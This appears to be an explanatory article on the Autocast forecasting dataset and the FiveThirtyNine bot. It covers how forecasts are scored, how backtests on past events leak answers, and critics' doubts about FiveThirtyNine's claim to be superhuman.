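# Autocast and FiveThirtyNine: testing whether AI can forecast world events

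## How forecasts are made, scored and tested on past events

Autocast is a dataset of questions from forecasting tournaments that ten researchers released in June 2022 to test whether neural networks can predict world events. FiveThirtyNine is a forecasting bot that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, announced on 8 September 2024. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika worked on both. Both teams asked language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text) about events that had already happened, and tried to hide the outcomes from the models.

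The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) backed the Autocast competition, but the sources here don't establish whether it helped fund the dataset. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Autocast, lists only universities as affiliations (UC Berkeley, MIT, Illinois and Oxford). Hendrycks co-founded CAIS that same year. CAIS's *AI Safety Research* page now includes the paper, but the list goes back to 2016, years before CAIS existed, so inclusion doesn't prove that CAIS paid for the work. The evidence is stronger for the competition, which advertised $625,000 in prizes and ran from 14 September 2022 to 17 April 2023. The ML Safety Newsletter, which CAIS's *Field Building* page lists as a CAIS project, announced the competition. On the competition's forum, a participant, hrosspet (2022), in *Source of funding*, quoted its FAQ, which named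 CAIS as the current funder. The organisers replied in January 2023 that they were still waiting to hear from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and that CAIS would cover the $125,000 round if Open Philanthropy could not.

### Judgmental forecasting and its platforms

Forecasters work in two broad ways. In statistical forecasting, a person builds and tunes a mathematical model of a quantity with a long record, such as monthly inflation, and does not adjust the model's individual outputs. Zou and colleagues note that this works well when past observations are plentiful and the conditions behind them have not changed much. In judgmental forecasting, people decide on the number themselves, using the news, what they already know, their reasoning about the particular case and sometimes a statistical model. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the chance that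 someone uses a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years, which cannot be calculated from a standard time series. Autocast and FiveThirtyNine are both attempts to automate judgmental forecasting.

Metaculus and Good Judgment Open are websites that publish questions about the future, collect probabilities from their users and score their accuracy. A usable question needs written rules for deciding the answer. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for entries on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of "Will Congress do a good job?", which is unusable because two honest people could disagree about the answer. Asking whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on 1 December 2026 is much better. But polls differ, so the best version also names the newspaper tracker, and the particular update, that will decide the answer. Even professional question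 writers fairly often fail to write clear enough rules, and platforms then have to annul questions or rule on disputes about them.

A question opens on a start date. Users enter a probability and can revise it as often as they like until the close date. The question "resolves" when the platform declares the answer, usually soon after the close. It can also resolve early. For example, a question about when a border will reopen ends on the day the border reopens.

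While the question is open, the platform combines its users' predictions into a crowd forecast. According to Zou and colleagues, Metaculus takes a median that gives recent predictions more weight, while Good Judgment Open takes the median of the most recent 40% of forecasts. The crowd forecast changes from day to day and tends to get more accurate as the close date approaches. A fair comparison between a machine and the crowd therefore has to use forecasts from the same date, or one side will have had access to more news.

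### Keeping score

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. If f is the stated probability and o is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), then

Brier score = (f − o)²

and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. Lower is better. Someone who gives an event 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 regardless, so 0.25 is the mark of a forecaster who claims to know nothing.

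Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If an event's real chance is p, the expected score of a forecast f is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero exactly when f equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

FutureSearch, a company that works on AI forecasting and declared its interest, pointed out in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (September 2024) that percent accuracy is not a proper score. Accuracy measures only whether forecasts fall on the correct side of 50%. If an event happens, forecasts of 51% and 99% both count as right, though their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.0001. If it does not happen, both count as wrong, though their Brier scores are 0.26 and 0.98. A forecaster judged only on accuracy therefore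 loses nothing by exaggerating their confidence. Zou and colleagues reported their yes-or-no results as percent accuracy, and *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), the post that announced FiveThirtyNine, did the same with its headline result.

Brier scores depend partly on how predictable the events are, because no skill can remove the leftover term p(1 − p). A perfect forecaster averages 0.25 on fair coin tosses but under 0.05 on events that each have a 5% chance. A low score may just mean the questions were easy, so Brier scores are comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions. Karger and colleagues enforce this by making every model answer the full set and filling in a stand-in forecast for any question it skips.

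Metaculus ran into this problem in its 2024 tournament for bots, which used a different scoring rule. One bot ranked 40th among the bots but first when Metaculus compared each bot with a team of human professionals. This was partly because the bot had given a song called "Rockstar" a 1% chance of winning a music award, and the song won. The professionals hadn't forecast that question, so the bot's mistake didn't count in the comparison with them. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Warren Hatch makes a similar complaint about later claims that AI has nearly caught up with the best humans. He says the human forecasts are two years old and today's models are answering completely different questions.

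It also takes many questions to distinguish forecasters of similar skill. If each event has a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected advantage of (0.6 − 0.7)² = 0.01 per question over one who says 60%. On any single question, the better forecaster comes out either 0.07 ahead or 0.13 behind, so it takes about 340 independent questions before the expected advantage is twice its standard error. Real questions are seldom independent. Metaculus asked whether each of 15 countries would confirm infections with a strain of mpox. Because the virus would probably either spread or stay contained, those questions carried much less information than 15 unrelated ones.

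Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about 70% of the events they put at 70% should happen. Zou and colleagues found that the crowd forecasts on their true/false questions were well calibrated. Calibration is useful but not enough to make a forecast informative. If 35% of a platform's questions resolve "yes", a person who answers 35% to every question is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events are more likely. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that calibration can even penalise useful forecasting. They also think the Brier score puts too much emphasis on questions with high base rates. Large errors on rare events barely affect it. For example, saying 1% when the true chance is 0.1% worsens the score by less than 0.0001 on average.

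### Four human standards

"As good as humans" can mean at least four things, and a system can pass one of these tests while failing the next.

The general public is the easiest group to beat. Karger and colleagues recruited 500 people through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a website for survey participants, and gave each person 20 questions and about an hour to answer them. The median public forecast scored 0.121. This overstates how well an ordinary person forecasts, because each median combined at least 40 people's answers, and such a median is usually more accurate than one person's guess.

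An experienced person who forecasts regularly on a platform should do better than a typical member of the public, but can still be much less accurate than the platform's crowd, meaning the combined forecast of all its users. In 2024, FutureSearch thought that AI forecasters could already be better than average or even experienced humans, but that it was very unlikely any of them came close to the crowd or to a forecaster in Metaculus's top 2%.

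A crowd's combined forecast beats most of its members' forecasts partly because of arithmetic. Suppose two people put an event at 60% and 90%. If it happens, they score 0.16 and 0.01, an average of 0.085, while their average forecast of 75% scores 0.0625. If it does not happen, they average 0.585, and the 75% forecast scores 0.5625. The combined forecast scores better by 0.0225 either way, which is the variance of the two forecasts, so averaging helps more when people disagree more. Platforms mostly use medians, which don't guarantee this improvement, but the pattern holds up in practice. Karger and colleagues cite a Metaculus analysis in which the combination of all forecasters consistently outperformed combinations of only the best 5, 10 or up to 30.

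One reader of FutureSearch's post remarked that Metaculus gives recent predictions more weight, so a crowd may beat an individual partly because the individual's forecast is out of date. If so, a bot that reads the latest news could match the crowd without especially good judgment.

FutureSearch proposed that, to count as "superhuman", a machine should consistently beat the crowd forecast on a large random sample of questions from a good platform. Another reader thought this bar unfairly high, because the crowd is better than nearly every human. FutureSearch answered that a few keen and clever individuals perform at roughly the crowd's level. FutureSearch's standard seems right, since a machine that only ties with the crowd has matched what a few people can already do alone.

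The hardest standard to match is the combined forecast of people chosen for their track records. Good Judgment, the company where Hatch works, calls its picks superforecasters. Metaculus calls its own picks Pros, and paid ten of them to forecast 100 questions in the 2024 bot tournament. In the study by Karger and colleagues, 39 superforecasters had nine days, and could read and discuss one another's reasoning for about half of that time. Their median forecast scored 0.096, while the public scored 0.121 on the same questions. For questions still open at the time of scoring, the platform's crowd forecast stood in for the outcome. Superforecasters also led by a few hundredths on the Good Judgment Open platform, where FutureSearch cites a wider gap, with a score of 0.146 for superforecasters in aggregate and 0.195 for all participants.

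### Retrodiction and live tests

The obvious way to test a forecaster is to ask questions nobody can answer yet, wait for the outcomes, and score the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues call this kind of live test the gold standard, but it can take months or years, and by then the model may be out of date.

Most researchers have therefore turned to retrodiction, also called backtesting. They choose a past date, try to limit the system to what people could have known then, and ask it about events that have happened since. Because the outcomes are already known, a team can score thousands of questions at once and compare a new model with an old one the same week. Human forecasters cannot practise like this. Zou and colleagues give the example of judging in hindsight how likely the Soviet collapse looked from 1980. Anyone who tries already knows that it happened, whereas a model can be trained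 only on text written before the collapse.

A test on past events works only if the model's training data and the news it receives both stop before the outcome. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date when the training data is supposed to end, and testers pick questions that resolved later. Forecasting systems also usually rely on retrieval, in which software finds relevant articles and adds their text to the model's input before it answers. These articles must all predate the forecast. Zou and colleagues built Autocast with a dated news archive for this purpose.

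Leakage occurs when information from after the forecast date reaches the forecaster. A model's published training cutoff doesn't rule this out, because developers publish cutoffs to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to support tests like these. The cutoff may cover only the main round of training, and data the developer collected later can include a little about subsequent events. The only safe limit is the model's release date, provided nobody has since added newer facts to its system prompt. News searches can also leak information. Publishers edit old pages without changing the date at the top, and a search engine that restricts results to 2019 still ranks them using what its makers have learned since.

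The choice of questions can also leak answers. Paleka and colleagues imagine a question written in 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. A forecaster who sees it in a 2025 backtest, and knows that testers only use questions with settled answers, can infer that the answer is "no" without knowing anything about her health.

Retrodiction sets also become less useful as models are trained on more recent data. A question about whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023 is a fair test for a model whose training data ends in 2022, but a model with data from 2024 could answer it from memory.

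A live test prevents all these leaks, because the outcome does not exist yet when the forecast is made. Karger and colleagues release 1,000 questions every two weeks and give teams entering models 24 hours to answer. In its 2024 tournament, Metaculus also had bots and Pros commit to their forecasts before it revealed the crowd's, so that neither could copy it. But live tests take longer, require paying expert forecasters and narrow the choice of subjects, since Metaculus needed questions that would resolve within the quarter. Metaculus has continued to run them, and its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* opened on 5 January 2026 with a prize pool of $58,000.

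## Autocast: a benchmark built from past forecasting questions

Zou and colleagues built Autocast because skilled human forecasters are scarce, so institutions can ask them only a few questions. They hoped that automated forecasts would help political leaders make better decisions. In an appendix on existential risk, they argued that this could make a large war less likely, and therefore also a rush to turn AI into weapons. In the same appendix, they cautioned that tournaments mostly help people refine probabilities between about 5% and 95%, while the worst disasters may be ones nobody thought to ask about. They added that leaders may treat a 3% risk as no risk, or put off a decision while they wait for a better forecast. They also worried that research on forecasting could make AI more capable in general, and wrote that safety researchers should stop working on it if they could not avoid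 this.

### The questions and the news archive

The October 2022 version of the dataset contains 6,707 questions, all that the team could collect from three public tournaments: Metaculus, Good Judgment Open and CSET Foretell (later INFER). About 31% concern politics, and the rest are mostly about science, the economy and social matters such as Covid-19. Some questions are true/false, such as whether a Tesla would demonstrate full autonomy before the end of 2021. Others are multiple-choice, such as how many vacancies the US Supreme Court would have that year (0, 1, 2, or 3 or more). The rest ask for a number or a date.

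Each entry includes the resolution rules, background information, links that tournament participants posted, and the crowd's forecasts while the question was open. Nearly half the questions had no answer yet, and some were about events decades away. Researchers can still train a model on unresolved questions by using the crowd forecast in place of the answer, but the test set contains only resolved questions.

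An earlier dataset, ForecastQA (Jin and colleagues, 2021), also tested models on news events. Paid crowdworkers with no forecasting experience wrote its questions, and Zou and colleagues found that many of the questions were ambiguous or made no sense, such as "In July 2019, will an article say there were no volunteers in 2016?" People also answered the questions after the events, when they might already have known what happened. Autocast improved on both points by using questions from experienced writers and forecasts that people made before the outcomes were known.

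Autocast also includes more than 200GB of news articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The articles run from 2016 to mid-2022 and are sorted by publication date, so a program can limit its search to articles available on a given day.

Zou and colleagues split the Autocast questions by date. Those that closed or resolved before 11 May 2021 went into the training set, which the model learns from, and later ones went into the test set. This left 2,815 resolved questions for training and 907 for testing. Machine learning researchers normally split their data at random, but that would have leaked answers here. For example, a training question about whether President Biden would pass a stimulus bill reveals the answer to a test question about whether Trump would win in 2020.

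They also balanced the true/false questions by adding the opposite of each one, so a model that always answers "no" scores 50%. A version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, wrote the reversed questions, and the team checked them by hand. With these included, the test set has 1,292 questions: 775 true/false, 176 multiple-choice and 341 numerical.

This balancing leaves a possible shortcut. If 60% of the original questions resolved "no", a model could be right 60% of the time, without knowing anything about the events, by answering "no" to every question with ordinary wording and "yes" to every reversed one. The reversed questions also add little independent evidence, because a question and its opposite depend on the same event.

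### The baseline models

Zou and colleagues tested four kinds of model, in several sizes. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets.

UnifiedQA, a model that other researchers had trained to answer many kinds of questions, was given the Autocast questions without news or any training in forecasting. It had not been trained on numerical questions, so the team gave it a random guesser's score on those.

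T5, a general language model from Google, also received no news, but the team first trained it on Autocast's past questions and their answers. Its original training data predated 2020, so that data could not have covered the events in the test set.

FiD Static added news to T5 using Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a method of combining texts. A keyword-matching formula called BM25 searched the archive for articles resembling the question. A model then re-ranked the results, and the system kept the top ten articles from the whole period when the question was open. T5 processed each article together with the question, up to 512 tokens (roughly, word fragments), and then combined all ten to produce one answer.

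FiD Temporal was closer to how people forecast, because it made a new forecast every day. It used the trained FiD Static model to turn each day's top article into a list of numbers, then fed these lists in order to GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, which produced the forecasts. GPT-2 was trained to match the average of each day's crowd forecast and the final outcome. If the crowd gave an event 60% and it later happened, that day's target was 80%. The crowd forecasts were included so that the model could learn from their changes which news mattered, since the outcome alone shows only who was right in the end.

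### Scores

The team measured percent accuracy on true/false and multiple-choice questions. For numerical questions, they placed the allowed answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and measured how far the model's guess was from the truth. They then combined the three results:

Score = (T/F accuracy + multiple-choice accuracy − numerical error) / 2

The largest FiD Static model scored (65.4 + 35.8 − 19.9) / 2, or about 40.6. The crowd scored (92.4 + 81.0 − 8.5) / 2, or about 82.5. A perfect forecaster would score 100, but random guessing scores 18.8 rather than zero. FiD Static therefore covered about a third of the distance between random guessing and the crowd. These are the results for the largest model of each kind:

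| Forecaster | Score | True/false (%) | Multiple-choice (%) | Numerical error (lower is better) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human crowd | 82.5 | 92.4 | 81.0 | 8.5 | – |
| FiD Static | 40.6 | 65.4 | 35.8 | 19.9 | 2.8 billion |
| FiD Temporal | 40.1 | 62.9 | 36.9 | 19.5 | 4.3 billion |
| T5 | 32.5 | 60.0 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 2.8 billion |
| UnifiedQA | 22.8 | 54.9 | 25.1 | 34.5 | 2.8 billion |
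| Random guessing | 18.8 | 50.0 | 22.1 | 34.5 | – |

News improved the scores. Averaged over all sizes, FiD Temporal scored 37.8, which is 15% higher than T5's 32.9. Larger models did better mainly when they had news. FiD Static's score rose from 33.5 to 37.4 to 40.6 as it grew from 0.2 to 2.8 billion parameters, while T5's stayed between 32 and 34. Some of these differences are small for a test of this size. With 176 multiple-choice questions, an accuracy of 36% has a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points, so the one-point gap between the two largest FiD models could easily be chance. T5's 60% on true/false questions is also hard to interpret, because the shortcut from reversed wording might explain some of it.

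The daily crowd forecasts improved calibration more. Zou and colleagues sorted the true/false and multiple-choice forecasts into groups of 50 and compared the stated confidence in each group with how often the forecasts were right. The calibration error was 40% for the largest FiD Static model, 17% for FiD Temporal and 8% for the crowd. The combined score doesn't reflect FiD Temporal's better calibration because it uses percent accuracy.

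The crowd's 92.4% accuracy comes from its final forecast before each question closed, when the outcome was sometimes nearly certain, so it doesn't show that crowds can predict world events months ahead with that accuracy. The models could also use news right up to the close or resolution. On questions open for at least two months, both the crowd and a combination of the two largest FiD Temporal models became more accurate as the resolution date approached.

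Autocast had fewer than 1,000 numerical training questions, and their answers ranged over many orders of magnitude. Zou and colleagues therefore built a second dataset, IntervalQA, from about 30,000 numerical questions taken from trivia, mathematics and reading tests, which cover fixed facts rather than future events. A model has to give ranges at confidence levels from 50% to 95%. Its 80% ranges, for example, should contain the true answer 80% of the time. They trained four versions of the DeBERTa-v3 model on this task. The calibration error fell from 19.1 for the smallest to 13.5 for the largest, and the typical range became about seven times narrower.

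### The prize competition and later systems

The Autocast team ran the $625,000 competition to get other researchers to close the gap with the crowd. The ML Safety Newsletter gave a sample question about whether North Korea would launch a missile with a range of at least 10,000 km before 2023, and said a $100,000 warm-up round would end on 10 February 2023. By the end of December 2022, the organisers had moved that deadline to 16 June on their website. hrosspet (2022) complained in *Competition deadline changed?* that the organisers hadn't announced the change on the forum, and another entrant called their handling of it disrespectful to people who had already put in work. Neither date matches the 17 April end date on the Autocast competition page.

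It is unclear whether the organisers ever awarded the prizes. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, wrote that no machine learning system in the competition came close to human forecasters. Jacob Steinhardt, who also co-authored Autocast, was on their team.

*AutoCast++* (Yan, Seraj and colleagues, 2023) made the next advance on the dataset itself by using the news better. It kept the basic design of FiD Static but changed its input. The system first found 50 articles with BM25, and GPT-3 rated each one's relevance to the question from 0 to 4. The system then multiplied this rating by a recency weight, which was higher at the stages of a question's life when the crowd's accuracy typically rose fastest, and kept the ten highest-scoring articles. GPT-3 summarised these before T5 made the forecast.

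With the smallest model, accuracy rose from 29.6% to 43.8% on multiple-choice questions and from 62.0% to 66.7% on true/false questions, and numerical error fell from 24.5 to 19.8. The gains over the largest FiD Static model were smaller. AutoCast++ reached 44.1% on multiple-choice and 67.9% on true/false questions, with almost no change in numerical error. Model size therefore made little difference with AutoCast++. The largest model scored 46.1 by Autocast's formula, far below the crowd's 82.5. Most of the improvement came from the relevance ratings and summaries, which alone raised the smallest FiD Static model's multiple-choice accuracy to 42.1%.

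Some of these questions required little forecasting, as an example from Yan and colleagues shows. It asked how many Atlantic hurricanes would reach Category 4 or above between 5 July and 30 November 2019. The system retrieved an article from 29 November, which reported that the season had included two Category 5 hurricanes, Dorian and Lorenzo. The correct answer was two, and with one day left, the model mostly had to find it in the text.

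Halawi and colleagues collected new questions and asked for forecasts earlier. Their test set had 914 yes-or-no questions from five platforms, all opened after 1 June 2023, when their models' training data was supposed to have ended. They simulated forecasts on up to five dates per question, mostly near the start. For a question open for 70 days, the dates fall roughly on days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69. They set these dates using the planned close date because the resolution date can reveal the answer. If a question asks whether an event will happen by June and resolves in March, the event almost certainly happened.

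Their system worked in several steps:

- GPT-4 broke the question into smaller ones and wrote search queries for two news services.
- GPT-3.5 discarded irrelevant articles and summarised the rest, and the system kept the 15 most relevant summaries.
- GPT-4 gave arguments for and against the event, weighed them, and checked its first estimate for overconfidence and against how often similar events had happened before.
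- The system combined three forecasts from GPT-4 with three from a version that the team had trained further, using an average that reduces the effect of extreme values.

To train that second version, the team generated 73,632 forecasts with written reasoning on older questions. They kept those that scored better than the crowd, but threw out any that differed from the crowd's forecast by more than 15 percentage points, since a bold guess that happened to be right could teach the model overconfidence. This left 13,253 forecasts, and they trained on the 6,000 most recent.

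The full system had a Brier score of 0.179 and an accuracy of 71.5%, compared with 0.149 and 77.0% for the crowd. GPT-4's Brier score was 0.206 without news or extra training and 0.186 with news added, so most of the improvement came from the news search. The system did worst relative to the crowd on questions where the crowd was nearly certain, because it rarely gave very low probabilities. Halawi and colleagues suspected that safety training made the model hedge.

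They also reported that the system beat the crowd if it could choose when to forecast. On early dates when there were at least five relevant articles and the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd scored 0.247. This is weak evidence of skill, because always answering 50% would have scored 0.25 and the system had to know the crowd's forecast to decide which questions to answer. More practically, mixing one part of the system's forecast with four parts of the crowd's improved the crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146.

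The accuracy gap between machine and crowd was 27 points on Autocast but only 5.5 points on Halawi and colleagues' questions. They took the crowd's lower accuracy as a sign that their questions were harder. Timing probably explains part of it too, because Autocast used the crowd's last forecast, while Halawi and colleagues averaged over several dates, many of them early. Their system was clearly much better than Autocast's baselines, but comparing the two gaps exaggerates how quickly machines were catching up.

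### Why the test set expired

Zou and colleagues warned that a model trained on text from after mid-2021 would not be forecasting when it answered the test questions. One of them reported in the comments on *Paper: Forecasting world events with neural nets*, a forum post about the dataset, that Metaculus users' median prediction for when AI would reach near-human performance on these exact questions was 2026. A high score by then would have proved little, because current models have trained on text from after the events. Yan and colleagues avoided newer language models in 2023 for this reason. Zou and colleagues planned to keep adding questions to Autocast, but in 2024 Halawi and colleagues described it as covering questions only up to 2022.

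Telling a model to ignore what it knows is not a reliable fix. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which describes Autocast as the first large-scale dataset of its kind, cites research showing that language models fail to "simulate ignorance" of events from before their knowledge cutoffs.

Researchers now use the old questions to study leakage. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) gave 1,942 Autocast questions to three recent models, all with training cutoffs after the events, and told them to use only information from before a set date. They split each model's written reasoning into separate claims, checked when the public could first have known each one, and weighted the claims by how much they affected the forecast. Claims from after the set date made up 5.2% of the total weight for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for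 Claude Sonnet 4. The figures were 0.6% or less on newer questions whose outcomes the models could not have seen in training. Actual leakage could be higher, since a model may use a remembered outcome without mentioning it. The models evidently did not recall every answer, since their Brier scores on the Autocast questions were between 0.13 and 0.20.

Even a faint memory of the outcome can distort a test. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models leakage as a shift in the forecast towards the true outcome. If memory moves the forecast a fraction w of the way there, the remaining error is (1 − w) times its original size, and the Brier score falls by a fraction w(2 − w). Suppose that, without leakage, a model would give 40% to an event that then happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls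 by three quarters, to 0.09. The effect is largest on events that surprised people and that the training data covered well.

This makes it difficult to correct a modern model's Autocast score for leakage. A common check compares a model's results on questions from before and after its cutoff, but Zhang and Stadie found that four of five leading models looked contaminated even on questions they could not have memorised. Models legitimately know more about events close to their cutoff, which produces the same pattern as leakage. One of their alternatives looks for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, and another compares the model with a similar one that has not seen the answers. Both need questions from before and after the tested model's cutoff, but Autocast's resolved questions all predate every current model's cutoff.

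## FiveThirtyNine: how it worked and what its makers measured

Phan and colleagues presented FiveThirtyNine as an answer to Nate Silver, the election forecaster who founded the website FiveThirtyEight. In Conversations with Tyler's *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players (Ep. 219)* (2024), a podcast interview from July, Silver had said that AI would need "15 or 20 [years]" to become superhuman at forecasting. They quoted him and announced a bot that they said was already superhuman. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*, Silver later gave AI 10–15 years to match top human forecasters, while the podcast's host, Tyler Cowen, expected it to take one or two.

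The release consisted of the announcement, a four-page technical report called *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, and a free demo that gave a probability for any question a user typed in. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024), Scott Alexander doubted the main claim but praised the demo as the first high-quality AI forecaster he knew of that was free to the public. Phan and colleagues hoped that chatbots, news sites and social media would include such forecasts. They suggested, for example, that a bot could tell policymakers how likely China was to steal the trained parameters of OpenAI's models.

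Hendrycks also predicted that AI forecasters "will soon automate most prediction markets", the sites where people bet on future events, according to The Decoder's *CAIS claims their AI forecaster "FiveThirtyNine" beats human experts*. Two years later, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* described prediction markets as a multi-billion-dollar industry. AI forecasters haven't made the markets unnecessary, though the industry's size doesn't show how much of the trading is automated.

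### How the bot worked

FiveThirtyNine was a set of instructions for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, combined with a web search. Its makers did not train GPT-4o any further. By FutureSearch's count, the whole system came down to two prompts. The first asked GPT-4o to write search queries for relevant news and opinion articles. Software then ran the searches and put the articles into the second prompt, which told GPT-4o to:

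1. summarise the key facts, using the articles and what it already knew;
2. give reasons why the event might and might not happen, and rate the strength of each;
3. weigh the reasons together, allowing for the news media's preference for negative and sensational stories;
4. state a tentative probability;
5. check whether that number made sense, and move it up or down if necessary;
6. give a final probability.

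When asked whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 election, the bot answered 52%. Its prompt instructed GPT-4o to behave like an "AI that is superhuman at forecasting" and to make its final probability calibrated. That instruction doesn't guarantee calibration, so checking whether it worked requires comparing the bot's forecasts with actual outcomes.

FiveThirtyNine used a newer model than the system Halawi and colleagues had published seven months earlier, but its design was much simpler. The earlier system still trailed the crowd. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI 81 Alpha Proteo* that FiveThirtyNine's reasoning did not look good enough to produce superhuman forecasts. He thought it might still do fairly well because it reliably gathered basic information and avoided silly mistakes, which people on forecasting sites often fail to do.

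### The test on 177 questions

Phan and colleagues tested the bot by retrodiction, a method they took from Autocast. They asked it about 177 past events on Metaculus and compared its answers with the crowd's. They assumed GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and limited the search to articles published before a set date. Phan's team also filtered out articles that obviously contained later information, according to Paleka and colleagues. Critics soon disputed whether these precautions worked.

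In the main result, the bot's accuracy was 87.7% ± 1.4 and the crowd's was 87.0%. The gap of 0.7 percentage points amounts to about one of the 177 questions.

The announcement does not define accuracy, but it almost certainly means the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%. The crowd's 87.0% then corresponds to 154 correct answers out of 177. One reader guessed that accuracy meant the average probability given to the correct answer, but this does not fit the Brier scores. If a calibrated forecaster gives an event probability p, the expected probability on the wrong answer is 2p(1 − p), twice the expected Brier score of p(1 − p). The crowd's Brier score was 0.0952, so a calibrated crowd would have put about 19% on the wrong answer and scored about 81% by this definition, well below the reported 87.0%.

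It is also unclear what the ± 1.4 covers. With 177 independent questions and an accuracy of 87.7%, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 2.5 points. The ± 1.4 probably describes how much the bot's results varied across repeated runs on the same questions. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the copy of the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that it did not include even a basic significance test.

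Another commenter there quoted the report's line that "we sample 5 forecasts" per question and average the metrics across them. The commenter worried that these were five individual people's forecasts, which would mean the bot had beaten only a typical Metaculus user. FutureSearch first read the line the same way, but withdrew the criticism after readers pointed out that the five forecasts were more likely the bot's own. On that reading, the method slightly understates the bot's ability, because averaging the five probabilities before scoring them would have given a Brier score at least as good.

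More seriously, the announcement does not explain why these 177 questions were used, how many resolved "no", or how long before the outcome the forecasts were made. A few details came out later in the comments on a prediction market about the claim, apparently including a minimum of 20 forecasters per question. A crowd of 20 is small, and some of its members may not have updated their forecasts for weeks.

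The crowd's Brier score was 0.0952 on these 177 questions, compared with 0.149 on Halawi and colleagues' questions, which suggests that the 177 were fairly easy or that the forecasts came late. When most outcomes are fairly predictable, a good forecaster and a mediocre one agree on most of them, so the comparison depends on a few surprises.

### Brier scores and Platt scaling

On the Brier score, the bot lost to the crowd until its makers adjusted its answers. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's analyses and other research, gives the figures:

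| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| FiveThirtyNine, as it answered | 0.0999 |
| Metaculus crowd | 0.0952 |
| FiveThirtyNine, after Platt scaling | 0.0934 |

Platt scaling is a formula that corrects a forecaster who is consistently too cautious or too bold. It turns a probability f into a new one, f′:

f′ = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × ln(f / (1 − f)) + b))

The expression ln(f / (1 − f)) is the logarithm of the odds. The parameter a stretches or shrinks it, and b shifts every forecast towards "yes" or "no". When b is 0, forecasts stay the same if a is 1 and move away from 50% if a is more than 1.

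*AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a later forecasting system, sets a to √3, or about 1.73. With b at 0, this raises a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) to 92% (odds of 4^1.73, or about 11 to 1). The Brier score then improves from 0.04 to 0.007 if the event happens, but worsens from 0.64 to 0.84 if it doesn't. The change therefore improves the average score only if events forecast at 80% happen more than about 86% of the time.

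There are good reasons to think that language models need this kind of correction. Halawi and colleagues had found that their system rarely gave very low probabilities, and the 2026 synthesis reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier scores of bots in Metaculus's tournaments by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Using it is legitimate, but Phan and colleagues rescaled only the bot's forecasts. FutureSearch suggested that a fair test would involve rescaling the crowd's forecasts in the same way and checking whether the bot still won.

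Nobody can tell from the published scores how much rescaling would have helped the crowd. If the crowd's forecasts were already well calibrated, as they were in Autocast, it would have made little difference. But the bot's final lead was only 0.0018, so a very small improvement would have closed the gap. *AIA Forecaster* later made a fairer comparison by rescaling the human superforecasters' forecasts as well.

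It is also unclear what data Phan and colleagues used to fit the two parameters. A forecaster should fit parameters on one set of questions and test them on another. Fitting them to the 177 test questions would have used the answers to improve the forecasts. The benefit would be small with only two parameters. By a rough rule from linear regression, they would lower an error of 0.1 by about 2 × 0.1 / 177, or 0.001, through chance alone. That is much less than the total improvement of 0.0065, but more than half of the bot's lead over the crowd.

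This lead would mean little even if the parameters had been properly fitted. Across 177 questions, 0.0018 adds up to 0.32 points. A single question would account for all of it if the crowd gave an event a 90% chance, the bot gave it 70%, and it didn't happen. Before scaling, the bot trailed by a total of 0.83 points, which a few such questions could also explain. If no answers leaked, the test suggests that the bot and the crowd were about equally good on these questions, but it is too small to show which was better.

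### From "crowd level" to "superhuman"

Phan and colleagues argued that the bot performed about as well as crowds of experienced forecasters, and that "since crowds are for the most part superhuman, so is FiveThirtyNine." The forum version uses softer wording, introducing FiveThirtyNine simply as an AI forecasting bot and calling it superhuman in a sense similar to crowds.

The argument holds only if the result on 177 Metaculus questions applies to forecasting in general. Metaculus question writers choose events that the public can follow and that will have a clear outcome. The demo accepted any question, including badly worded ones and ones about subjects with no news coverage. The test offers little evidence of how well it forecasts those.

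It also depends on the crowd being superhuman. This is true if "superhuman" means better than nearly any one person, but a few individuals do about as well as the crowd, and teams of selected forecasters do better. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested newer models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best models had Brier scores that ostensibly beat the crowd's but were still significantly worse than those of a group of experts.

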